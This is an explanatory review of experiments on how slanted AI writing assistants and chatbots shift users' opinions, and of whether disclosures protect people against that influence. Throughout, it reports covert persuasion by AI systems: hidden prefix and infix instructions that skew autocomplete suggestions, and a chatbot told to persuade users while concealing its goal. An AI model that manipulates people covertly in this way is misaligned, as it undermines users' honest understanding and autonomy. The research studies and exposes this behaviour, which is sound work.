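# How opinionated AI writing assistants shift their users' views, and whether disclosing AI involvement protects anyone

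## Influence without an argument, and four things a disclosure can say

An AI writing assistant is software that suggests words or whole sentences while a person types. Most current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The assistant's suggestions can favor one side of a disputed question. Researchers have studied whether such suggestions shift users' own views, and whether it helps to tell users that AI is involved or what the AI is doing.

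Suppose a woman with mixed feelings about social media is replying to an online post that asks whether it is good for society. She types "Social media has made it" and pauses, and her writing assistant suggests "easier to stay close to friends who have moved away." That is true enough, so she presses tab to accept it. When she starts a sentence about a drawback, the assistant suggests something about small shops that found customers online, which she ignores. She writes most of the post herself, but nearly every suggestion she sees favours social media. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment built around this situation. Co-writing means composing a text with a model that offers continuations the writer can accept, edit or ignore.

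### Latent persuasion

The model in this example is opinionated, meaning it produces one side of a question more often than the other. The lean is in the suggestions taken together, and no single suggestion has to be false or extreme. An operator can create it with an instruction the writer never sees, such as one to explain why social media is good. It can also come from the model's training without anyone having chosen it.

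Jakesch and colleagues coined the term latent persuasion for the influence an opinionated model has on its users' views without openly making an argument. They contrast it with conventional persuasion, in which someone composes and delivers a message to convince an audience, as in a speech or an advertisement. The audience can usually tell that the speaker wants something from them. A writing assistant's text instead appears in the middle of the user's own sentence, in her own voice and without addressing her, and if she keeps it, she is the one asserting it.

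The other comparison is with a nudge, a change in how options are laid out that makes one of them easier to take. The best-known nudge is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan. Jakesch and colleagues present latent persuasion as an extension of this idea from choices to opinions, since the assistant makes some views easier to express than others. The analogy is imperfect because a default works through inaction, whereas the writer has to press a key to accept a suggestion. A default is also visible on the form, next to its alternatives, while the writer sees only the assistant's suggestions and not the ones a balanced model would have made. Policymakers and even the system's developers may not notice the assistant's lean, which may vary by user, product and context.

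### Writers, readers and chatbot users

The first person an opinionated model can influence is the writer using it. She sees its views in fragments and decides whether to accept each one, usually while her mind is on what she wants to write next.

Readers see the finished post under a human name and cannot tell which sentences began as AI suggestions. They may form a wrong picture of both the writer and social media. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines this risk by comparing how readers perceive the same writers through paragraphs the writers composed alone and through AI-assisted paragraphs they edited and approved. If many posts lean the same way because their writers used the same model, readers may also misjudge what people in general think.

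A chatbot user knows that there is another party to the conversation. In many experiments the chatbot argues openly for a position, as a conventional persuader would, though its aim may still be hidden. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, instructed their chatbot to win users over to a policy and not to tell them that this was its goal. Latent persuasion in the strict sense describes the situation of someone writing with an AI assistant better than that of a chatbot user, so a disclosure that works in a chat may not work in a text editor.

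### Four disclosures

The main reason to expect a disclosure to help comes from research on advertising. In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out a model of persuasion knowledge, which is a person's recognition that someone is trying to persuade them, and by what means. People who recognise an attempt can resist it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a disclosure changes responses when it tells people something about intent that they do not already know, and adds little when the intent is obvious.

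An authorship label is a notice that AI generated a text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) told some participants that a message about public policy came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told a third group nothing about who wrote it. The AI label could have made the message less persuasive if readers trusted AI sources less than human ones, or more persuasive if they credited the model with expertise.

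Labels of this kind are often vague. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) gives the example of "AI was used in manuscript preparation", which doesn't show what the AI did, where, how extensively, or whether anyone reviewed the result. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on labels in journalism, distinguishes labels that explain how content was made from labels that warn of possible consequences. Authorship labels are the first kind, so even a detailed one could show readers exactly which sentences a model drafted without revealing that the model favoured one side.

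An identity disclosure is a notice to users that they are interacting with an AI system. EU law has required chatbot providers to give this notice since August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr displayed the words "you are chatting with an AI chatbot" on a card before the conversation and on a banner during it. The card also carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge. The words "AI generated" can thus be an authorship label on a post and an identity disclosure in a chat, and a person may learn something from them in only one of those places.

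A slant warning is a notice that a model is or may be biased, and it may or may not give the direction of the bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used both kinds in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Their undirected warning cautioned that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to balance them. Their directed warning told participants that the training data leaned toward the political side they opposed, and that the model might "inadvertently" reflect this. Both warnings described a tendency in the model and left open whether anyone was trying to persuade participants. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists, but neither warning mentioned those instructions.

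An intent disclosure is a notice that a system is trying to persuade, and of what. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants the position that the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. An intent disclosure sometimes overlaps with a slant warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, wrote a general warning, true of any model, that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and "may present information in a biased or selective way". Their specific version added that in this case the AI "was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with a particular statement. The general version is a slant warning that hints at motive, and the addition makes it an intent disclosure.

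The table applies an example of each notice to the question about social media.

| Disclosure and example | What the writer learns | What the reader learns | What the chatbot user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship label: "AI generated parts of this text." | Nothing; she accepted the suggestions herself | That a model had a hand in the post, but not which side it favoured | Almost nothing, if the user already knows it is a chatbot |
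| Identity disclosure: "You are interacting with an AI system." | Very little; she opened a writing tool | Nothing about the post; he is not interacting with the system | Something new only if the user took the chatbot for a person |
| Slant warning: "This model may favour one side." | That the suggestions may lean, and which way if the notice names a direction | That the post may lean further than its writer would have alone | That the answers may be selective |
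| Intent disclosure: "This system has instructions to convince you that social media is good." | That somebody chose the lean, and its direction | That somebody set the model to promote a view through other people's posts | The aim of the conversation, which the chatbot may be hiding |

When a lean comes out of training, nobody has an intent to disclose, so the most a provider can honestly offer is a slant warning. To name the direction, the provider would first have to measure the lean. Readers of a post won't see a warning shown in the writer's editor unless the writer or the platform passes it on. Researchers may give the notice before or during exposure, or debrief participants afterwards by telling them that the material was biased.

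### How the studies measure influence

An attitude shift is a difference in stated opinion after exposure, which researchers can measure against a control group. They randomly assign people to write with or without the slanted assistant, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else. Jakesch and colleagues relied on this comparison and took no rating before the writing task, because people who have just committed themselves to a view may stick to it. Other researchers also compare each person's answers before and after exposure. Gallegos and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this with ratings from 0 to 100, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in people's initial opinions.

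A before-and-after change can mislead without a comparison group. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. The chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments argued against each participant's starting position, except near the middle of the scale, where the direction was random. Some movement toward the chatbot's side could therefore have occurred without it. Comparing participants who saw a warning with those who did not avoids this problem, since the drift affects both groups. In studies of influence, "control group" means people who never interact with the model, while in most studies of disclosure it means people who interact with the same model without seeing the notice.

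In an invented example, 600 people write about social media and rate it from 0 to 100 before and after. Two hundred write alone, and their average rating rises by 1 point. Another 200 write with an assistant that favours social media, and theirs rises by 7. The remaining 200 use the same assistant after reading a warning about its slant, and theirs rises by 5. The assistant's influence is 7 − 1 = 6 points without the warning and 5 − 1 = 4 points with it.

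Effects measured in points are hard to compare across studies that use different scales. DiGiuseppe and Robison, for instance, measured agreement from 0 to 4. Cohen's d divides the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If the individual changes in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the assistant's influence is 6/20, or d = 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, though Jakesch and colleagues call 0.5 large.

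Studies of warnings often give a percentage instead. The warning in the example cut the influence from 6 points to 4, a reduction of 33%. If every participant had used the assistant, the researchers would have had only the raw changes of 7 and 5, and would have reported a reduction of 29%.

The 2-point gap between the warned and unwarned groups is an estimate, and another 400 people would have produced a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points, so the interval is −2 ± 1.96 × 2, or from −5.9 to +1.9. Because the interval includes zero, the effect of the warning is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data are consistent with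 a warning that removes nearly all of the assistant's 6-point influence (a 5.9-point reduction) and with one that slightly increases it.

This does not show that the warning did nothing, though Lakens (2017) observes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often draw conclusions of that kind. To avoid this error, he describes setting two bounds based on the smallest effect of interest, then running two one-sided tests, one against each bound, to check whether the true difference lies between them. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds, which is why some papers report 90% intervals next to 95% ones.

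If effects within 3 points of zero in either direction count as negligible, the example study has not shown that the warning's effect is negligible, because its 90% interval runs from −5.3 to +1.3 and crosses the lower bound. If a larger study with 2,000 people in each group found a gap of half a point, its 90% interval would run from about −1.5 to +0.5, within both bounds. Neither study would have found a statistically significant effect, but only the larger one supports calling the effect negligible.

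Setting the bounds of an equivalence test requires a judgement about how large an effect must be to matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set theirs at 3.7 points, or about d = 0.15, before collecting data. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between AI and human labels, but they note that even small effects may matter across a large population. Someone worried about a 2-point shift in a national electorate can accept the result of a test with 3-point bounds and still object to calling the effect "negligible".

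## Randomized experiments on writing with a slanted assistant

The question about social media comes from the experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues introduced latent persuasion. They took the question from ProCon.org, a site on controversial issues, because it is politically relevant but few people's views on it are too entrenched for discussion. They built a page that looked like a Reddit discussion and recruited 1,506 US adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a post asking whether social media is good for society and replied in at least five sentences. Participants were randomly assigned to write without an assistant (507 people), with one that favoured social media (508), or with one that was critical of it (491).

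### Steering the suggestions

The assistant ran on the most powerful version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered at the time. Whenever a participant stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor sent the text to the model, and a suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the pause. Each suggestion was at least two sentences long and appeared one letter at a time, with random delays that made it look as though someone else was typing. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep writing.

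A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers slanted its suggestions by adding hidden instructions to that text. They put the first, a prefix, before the participant's first word. This instruction was to explain why social media is good for society or, for the other group, why it is bad. The prefix was not enough in early trials, because when a participant argued strongly for the opposite side, the model's suggestions supported that side too. The researchers therefore added an infix, a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, which asked for one more sentence on the intended side. They also tried fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, but the fine-tuned models did not lean consistently.

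The infix makes this assistant a harsher test than an ordinary one, because writers with firm views kept receiving the other side's arguments. Without it, the suggestions would mostly have agreed with them. Even so, not every suggestion supported the intended side. Raters who reviewed a sample judged that 86% of the complete sentences did and that 8% were balanced. When the participant had begun the sentence and the model only finished it, 62% supported the intended side and 19% called social media both good and bad.

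### Effects on the posts and on opinions

Jakesch and colleagues split the participants' posts into 9,223 sentences and hired 500 other people to judge whether each sentence presented social media as good, bad, both or neither. Each judge read 25 sentences. When several judges marked the same sentence, they agreed 84.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 means people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree.

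People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, calling it bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as this control group to call it good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to call it bad (1.79 to 2.24). These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If these are odds ratios, the 28% of favourable sentences, which corresponds to odds of 0.39, rises to odds of 0.79, or about 44% of sentences. The 38% of critical sentences rises to about 55%.

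The researchers also scored each sentence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), counting "both" and "neither" as zero. On this scale, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 in its own direction. The standard deviation was 0.58, so the effect size was d = 0.5.

People may let a sentence stand that they don't quite believe, so the later survey of their opinions is a more important result than the shift in their text. In the control group, 35% of participants said social media is good for society and 33% said it is not. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant shifted answers by d = 0.22 relative to the control group, and the critical assistant shifted them by d = 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small by convention and less than half the size of the effect on the posts.

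Using two opposite slants strengthens the design. If only one group had used an assistant, any difference from the control group could have come from having an assistant at all, perhaps because it interrupted people or made the task easier. Here both assistant groups had the same software, and their views moved about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

### Whether participants noticed

Most participants did not copy their posts from the model. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. They wrote another 25% together with the model, usually by starting a sentence and letting the model finish it, and took 11.5% entirely from the suggestions. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the model. People who agreed with the assistant's side accepted more suggested text than people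 who disagreed.

After the survey, Jakesch and colleagues asked the people who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable." Only 10% of those whose opinion matched the model's slant noticed an imbalance. Among those with the opposite opinion, 30% noticed one, but more than half still agreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 15% of the participants whose views the assistant contradicted said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

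Participants also reported whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. About 34% of people on the model's side said it had, compared with about 20% of people on the other side. Those who already agreed with the model, and had accepted more of its text, were thus more likely to be aware of an influence.

These answers are good evidence that the slant was hard to see, but "balanced and reasonable" combines two questions, so someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no clear way to answer. The denials of influence are also hard to interpret, because the experiment shows a shift in the group but not which people changed their minds. A rise from 35% to 45% is compatible with most participants not having changed their minds, so many of those who reported no influence may have been right.

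The division into people who agreed and disagreed with the model is also flawed. Jakesch and colleagues took no rating before the writing task, so they asked participants at the end what they had believed before the discussion. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions alike on average, but the assistants shifted the recalled opinions by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people apparently remembered starting out closer to the model's position than they had, and the researchers would have counted some of them as having agreed with it all along.

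### Haste, convenience and guessing the purpose

Haste seems to have enlarged the assistants' effect on the posts without accounting for all of it. Paid participants have a reason to finish quickly, and accepting suggestions is quicker than typing. The posts would be weak evidence of persuasion if people accepted suggestions only to save time, so Jakesch and colleagues compared fast and slow writers. The assistants shifted the average sentence score by 0.38 among people who spent less than 160 seconds on the post, and by 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences.

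The comparison is limited because participants were not assigned to write fast or slowly. Accepting suggestions saves time, so finishing quickly may be a result of relying heavily on the assistant as well as a cause of it. Convenience is less likely to explain the survey answers, because participants gave them without the assistant and answering "yes" to a question about social media takes no longer than answering "no." It could still have contributed indirectly if people matched their answers to a post they had let the model write.

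Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered to match. To reduce this risk, Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main opinion question right after the writing task. They also asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most said it was about people's opinions of social media or how they use writing assistants, and about 14% mentioned an effect of the assistant on opinions.

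That 14% is large enough to matter when the effect is ten percentage points. Suppose 14% of the people with the favourable assistant guessed the purpose, and all of them said social media was good in order to please the researchers. About 35% of them would have said so anyway, so the false answers would add 14% × 65%, or about 9 points, which is nearly the whole difference. But every one of them would have had to recognise which way the assistant leaned and then go along with it. That is unlikely, given how few participants called the suggestions unbalanced, though a smaller amount of compliance could have inflated the result.

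The remaining weaknesses concern scope. Jakesch and colleagues tested a single topic, chosen because people were willing to think about it, with a slant much stronger than most products are likely to have. They measured opinions once, within minutes of the writing task, and six in ten participants leaned liberal. The researchers note that the experiment could also understate the influence of real assistants, because participants used this one for only a few minutes, whereas people use commercial ones regularly. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the team repeated the experiment on a different topic and again found that the assistants swayed participants.

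### Five more topics, and opinions recorded in advance

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and four colleagues published two more experiments in the journal *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total, also from Prolific. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 (a successor to GPT-3), which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about one of four other issues, and the assistant ran on GPT-4.

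The table shows which side the assistant took on each issue and the gist of one suggestion for each, as reported in *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), an article from the Brazilian news agency Folhapress.

| Issue | Side the assistant favoured | Gist of a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized testing in education | For | Tests are an efficient and objective way to assess students and identify their strengths and weaknesses |
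| Death penalty | Against | Its deterrent effect is largely a myth, and it violates the right to life |
| Voting rights for people with felony convictions | Against | Breaking the law suggests a lack of the judgement that responsible voting needs |
| Fracking | For | It creates jobs and makes the United States less dependent |
| Genetically modified crops | For | They give higher yields and resist pests, disease and bad weather |

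Opposing the death penalty is a liberal position in the United States, and supporting fracking is a conservative one. Using both kinds of slant guards against the possibility that writing with AI moves people left or right whatever its slant. But the assistant took only one side on each issue, so the 2026 experiments could not compare opposite slants, as the social media experiment did. They instead compared people who used the assistant with people who wrote without suggestions.

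After writing, participants rated their position on the issue from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure." In the first experiment, participants who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the control group, or nearly an eighth of the scale's range. How this compares with the d = 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 depends on how widely the answers spread. Half a point would be d = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 point and d = 0.33 with 1.5 points, both larger than the 2023 effect.

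This time the researchers hid the survey's purpose better by mixing the question with others on unrelated topics. In the second experiment, they also recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues had taken no earlier rating because participants might remember their answers and stick to them, which is less likely after a gap of weeks. Dolan reports that people who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions toward its side, while the control group did not shift. Neither warning participants about the bias nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the movement.

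Folhapress reports a significant change even among participants whose earlier ratings were extreme, though the researchers think the influence may be weaker on issues tied to identity or morality. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time anyway, so this result is convincing only to the extent that equally extreme people in the control group did not change their answers.

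Participants were no better at noticing the slant than those in 2023. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced," and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. One suggestion on the death penalty may help explain why. After a participant typed "In my view," the assistant continued with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Many Americans make this argument, and seeing it once gives no sign that later suggestions will take the same side.

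### People who accepted nothing

Among the people who saw suggestions, 30.8% in the first experiment and 35.3% in the second accepted none of them. These people's opinions shifted as well, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that this happened across the different topics. An assistant can thus influence writers who don't use its words, so a log of accepted suggestions, which a company could easily collect, would miss some of the people whose views had moved.

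The evidence for this is a little weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to see suggestions, but participants chose whether to accept them, so those who accepted none may differ from the control group in other ways. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept less from it. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing would have started further from the assistant's side than the control group, and comparing only final opinions would understate the shift. The second experiment avoids much of this problem because the researchers could compare each person's final answer with their own earlier one.

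### The same points as a list

To test whether the suggestions worked only because of the arguments they contained, the researchers gave a third group in the first experiment a static list of the model's arguments for standardized testing. These participants read the list and then wrote their essays without the assistant. The interactive suggestions shifted opinions more than the list did, so the arguments alone, delivered as a list, cannot account for the whole shift.

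It is harder to tell what the suggestions added, because the two groups' experiences differed in several ways. A person can skim a list, but a suggestion appears where the writer is already looking. It also continues her sentence, so it bears on what she was about to discuss. She sees the arguments throughout the task, which ends shortly before the survey, whereas the reader of the list saw them all before starting. Showing the list beside the essay throughout the task, or using slanted suggestions written in advance without regard to what the participant had typed, would help separate the effects of these differences.

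Because the assistant had more effect than the list, a notice that protects people from a persuasive text might still fail to protect someone writing with a slanted model. If people had changed their views only because they read persuasive arguments, the research on ordinary persuasive messages would largely apply to writing assistants too.

### Evidence from other teams

Jakesch, Advait Bhat, Lior Zalmanson and Mor Naaman worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 study, so the second is a replication by largely the same team. It also used the same kind of participants and a similar tool. The effect appeared on six topics and with three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the replication does less to rule out a problem common to the team's methods. No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of the shift in opinions, successful or failed.

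Other researchers have confirmed that slanted suggestions change what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Kenneth Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text leaned positive, and more negative ones when it leaned negative. It also cites a finding by Dhillon and colleagues that paragraph-length suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed more than shorter ones did.

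Baumler and Daumé's own experiment shows a limit to the assistant's influence on the text. They asked 414 people to write short stories, some of them with a tool that suggested up to three possible next words, as a phone keyboard does. For each of these stories, the suggestions came either from a model designed to follow stereotypes about gender and sexuality or from one designed to contradict them. The second model might suggest "she" for a doctor or a president. Its suggestions significantly increased the number of stories that went against the stereotype in some scenarios. But participants overrode them much more often than they overrode stereotypical ones, and stories that went against the stereotype did not become the majority in any scenario, even though every suggestion from the second model favored them.

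This is not a failed replication of the work on opinions, because the researchers measured stories rather than beliefs, and a single word can carry much less of an argument than two sentences can. It does suggest that a slant has less effect when it runs against a strong expectation, which fits the lower acceptance rates among people who disagreed with the assistant in 2023. Baumler and Daumé also caution that experiments with longer suggestions may overestimate the influence of whole phrases and paragraphs, because paid participants have less reason than ordinary users to make sure that a sentence says what they mean. This objection applies directly to the posts that Jakesch and colleagues collected, only indirectly to the opinions people gave afterwards, and hardly at all to people who accepted no suggestions.

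In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, readers judged 2,939 writers of political paragraphs to be more opinionated when AI had helped. The researchers measured how readers perceived the writers, not whether the writers' views had changed.

The other study, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the study of cause and effect in data) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this. They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the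 agent in any answer.

The result extends the pattern to people with relevant expertise, and it comes from a team outside the co-writing research, several of whose members work at the AI company Anthropic. Unlike in latent persuasion, the agent openly argued for its choice. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists may have gone along with the agent without being persuaded. Deferring to a competent agent may have seemed harmless, since both options were defensible and there was no right answer to check the choice against.

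### How long the shift lasts

In 2023, the team told Cornell's press office that it was looking into how long the effects last. The experiments published in 2026 still measured only short-term effects. Renato Vicente, a researcher at the University of São Paulo who was not involved in the work, told Folhapress that it shows a short-term influence but leaves open whether that influence lasts. He would like the research extended to other populations.

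Jakesch and colleagues justified the experiment as ethical partly by calling the change in opinion "likely transient" and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in advertising. They later contacted participants from the experiment and its pilots to explain what had happened, and 1,469 completed this follow-up. They asked for comments and provided a balanced overview of the arguments about social media, but they don't report measuring opinions again. Even a second measurement before the explanation would have covered only the effect of a single exposure. Someone who writes with the same assistant every day might become used to its slant, or might move a little further each time.

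There are conflicting hints about whether a biased AI's influence lasts after its help ends. Baumler and Daumé describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which people decided how much to bid for a rental house with advice from a biased AI. When the advice came with explanations, the bids became more biased against Black hosts, but this effect did not persist once the researchers took the advice away. In the co-writing experiments, by contrast, people answered the survey after the suggestions had stopped, so the influence lasted at least a few minutes beyond them.

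Conversations with a chatbot can have a longer-lasting effect. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people who had discussed an issue with an AI. Every persuasive strategy shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after one week. At seven weeks only arguments in the form of a story were still effective, though some overall change remained at eighteen weeks. However, a person composing a post is thinking about her own case rather than engaging with the other side's, as a chatbot user does, and may not remember later that the post contained another side.

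How long the shift in opinion lasts determines how much it matters outside an experiment. Naaman told Science News that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." For an assistant to do this, users' changed opinions on an issue such as fracking would have to last until polling day and change their votes. The two co-writing studies tested neither condition.

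## Interviews and writing logs on how the influence happens

The 2026 experiments found that slanted suggestions shift opinions more than a list of the same arguments does, but did not show why. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had proposed three ways an assistant might influence opinions. It might give people new information (informational influence), make them want to go along with a partner who seems to know the subject (normative influence), or change what they do while they are forming an opinion (behavioural influence). The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot establish which of these was at work, though some of its results bear on the question.

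### New arguments

Informational influence is the most familiar explanation. A suggestion mentions a benefit of social media that the writer had not considered, and it convinces her to view social media more favorably. Jakesch and colleagues reason that such a change should grow as the arguments accumulate, a pattern other researchers have observed when people write with a human partner.

To look for this pattern, they divided each post into fifths, each about one sentence long. The slant did not build up over the course of a post. People who wrote alone tended to open with two positive statements, continue with two more critical ones and end on a critical conclusion. People with the critical assistant also became more negative as they went on, but their sentences were more critical from the first one onward than those of people who wrote alone. People with the favourable assistant were more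 positive throughout.

Jakesch and colleagues count this against a purely informational explanation, but it is weak evidence because it describes the posts, not the writers' opinions. The assistant offered slanted text from the start, and any text people accepted counted towards their posts' scores. The posts could therefore lean evenly from beginning to end even if the writers' opinions changed gradually. A two-sentence suggestion can also contain a complete argument, so someone could have been convinced before finishing her first sentence. To track opinions, researchers would have to stop some people after one sentence and others after five, and ask them what they think.

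The researchers also suggest that the influence was partly subconscious, because most participants did not notice the lean. But a person can learn something from each suggestion without realising that the suggestions all support the same side. The weaker effect of the static list is better evidence that information explains only part of the influence.

### A partner who seems to know

Normative influence comes from a wish to meet other people's expectations and gain their acceptance. Some researchers argue that people apply the same social habits to computers, even when they know no person is involved. A writer might then feel she owes a helpful assistant some agreement. If so, a more humanlike assistant should have more influence, and its users should report feeling some pressure to agree with it.

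Among participants whose opinion the assistant supported, 84% said it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and few of the others denied this. But participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to comply with it. Jakesch and colleagues presented the assistant as a tool, although they did simulate typing.

The high ratings for expertise do not clearly support the normative explanation. People often accept what an expert tells them because the expert is probably right. That would be informational influence, which requires no wish to please the expert.

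### Inferring an opinion from one's own words

The behavioural explanation draws on psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people without a clear opinion work out what they think by looking at their own behaviour, much as an outside observer would. Bem played people a recording of a man praising a tedious task. Listeners who were told he had been paid $1 to praise it thought he had enjoyed the task more than listeners who were told $20 did. Because $1 was too little to explain his praise, they concluded that he meant it. Bem argued that people judge their own attitudes in the same way.

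A woman with mixed feelings about social media might likewise read the favourable post she has just written and conclude that she must favour social media. Nobody forced her to accept the suggestions, so she has no obvious outside reason for writing the post.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, lead author of the 2026 experiments, told Dolan that they were not designed to identify a specific mechanism, and named two possible ones besides self-perception. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. Someone who has written more favourably than she feels might change her opinion to match. The other is biased scanning, in which the arguments for one side become easier to bring to mind and may still be the first to occur to the writer when she reaches the survey.

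Dissonance and self-perception theories are hard to separate because both predict that opinions move towards what people have written. According to Greenwald (1975), their predictions differ when people have their initial attitude clearly in mind. Dissonance theory predicts more change in this case, because the conflict between attitude and behaviour is more obvious. Self-perception theory predicts less, because it holds that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only when their internal cues are weak or ambiguous.

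A co-writing experiment could use this difference by reminding half of the participants of an opinion they gave weeks earlier. The result might still be hard to interpret, because a reminder could also make people repeat their earlier answer just to appear consistent, which would look like support for self-perception.

Existing results do not settle whether self-perception theory explains the influence. Jakesch and colleagues observe that the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, as the theory would predict. But people who accepted more text were also more likely to have agreed with the assistant beforehand. In the 2026 experiments, opinions shifted even among people who had earlier given extreme ratings, and they should have had little need to infer their views from an essay.

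The shift among people who accepted no suggestions is also hard to explain. Biased scanning can explain it if reading a suggestion is enough to keep its argument in mind. Self-perception and dissonance can explain it only if the suggestions changed what these people typed themselves.

### Replaying the writing session

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about the effect of social media on society, with an assistant that was either favourable to social media or critical of it. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the earlier co-writing experiments. Immediately after writing, each participant joined a video call and watched a replay of their session, including every suggestion as it had appeared. The interviewer paused the replay at important moments and asked what they had been thinking.

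Theories of writing usually hold that writers first search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. The participants began this way. One recalled making friends during the pandemic, and another thought of a spouse who had lost friends in political arguments online. But the assistant offered a suggestion after about two seconds without typing, when a writer is often still thinking. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," said one participant, a trained writer. "I'm reading the sentence." That participant started typing faster to keep the suggestions from appearing.

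Once a suggestion is on the screen, the writer goes from asking herself what she thinks about social media to asking whether she agrees with a sentence about it. Participants described this as less work than coming up with their own sentence. Many also set a low standard for agreement. One participant accepted sentences because nothing in them contradicted what the participant had planned to say.

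Another participant had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which they had planned to cover, because "they weren't wrong." The participant checked whether the suggestions were true, but this did not correct for the assistant's selection of critical points. A warning that an assistant is biased may fail for the same reason, because it gives writers little cause to reject a sentence they believe.

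Well-written suggestions also made people less careful. One participant took the vocabulary as a sign that the suggestions came from someone who had researched the subject, and after about four sentences began pressing tab to accept suggestions without reading each one to the end. This seems to reflect trust in an expert more than a desire to please.

After accepting a suggestion, participants usually adapted it by shortening it, replacing words they would not use, or adding examples from their own lives. One participant accepted two general sentences about how social media connects people, felt a need to explain why, and went on to describe a personal experience. The same participant made another suggestion more cautious by deleting "overall" from a statement that social media is good for society overall, because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. In both cases,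 the participant added their own thinking after the model's suggestion had set the direction.

A suggestion could also affect the text even if the writer rejected it. One participant turned down a suggestion but kept thinking about it and wanted to write their own version of the idea. Two others disagreed with their assistant and wrote counterarguments. A writer who rejects a sentence about loneliness has still read it, and may be thinking about loneliness when she starts typing again.

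Bhat and colleagues use the term "reactive writing" for developing ideas by responding to text that someone or something else has supplied. The term described some participants less well than others. Three of the 19 experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion, and some tried to keep to their own plans.

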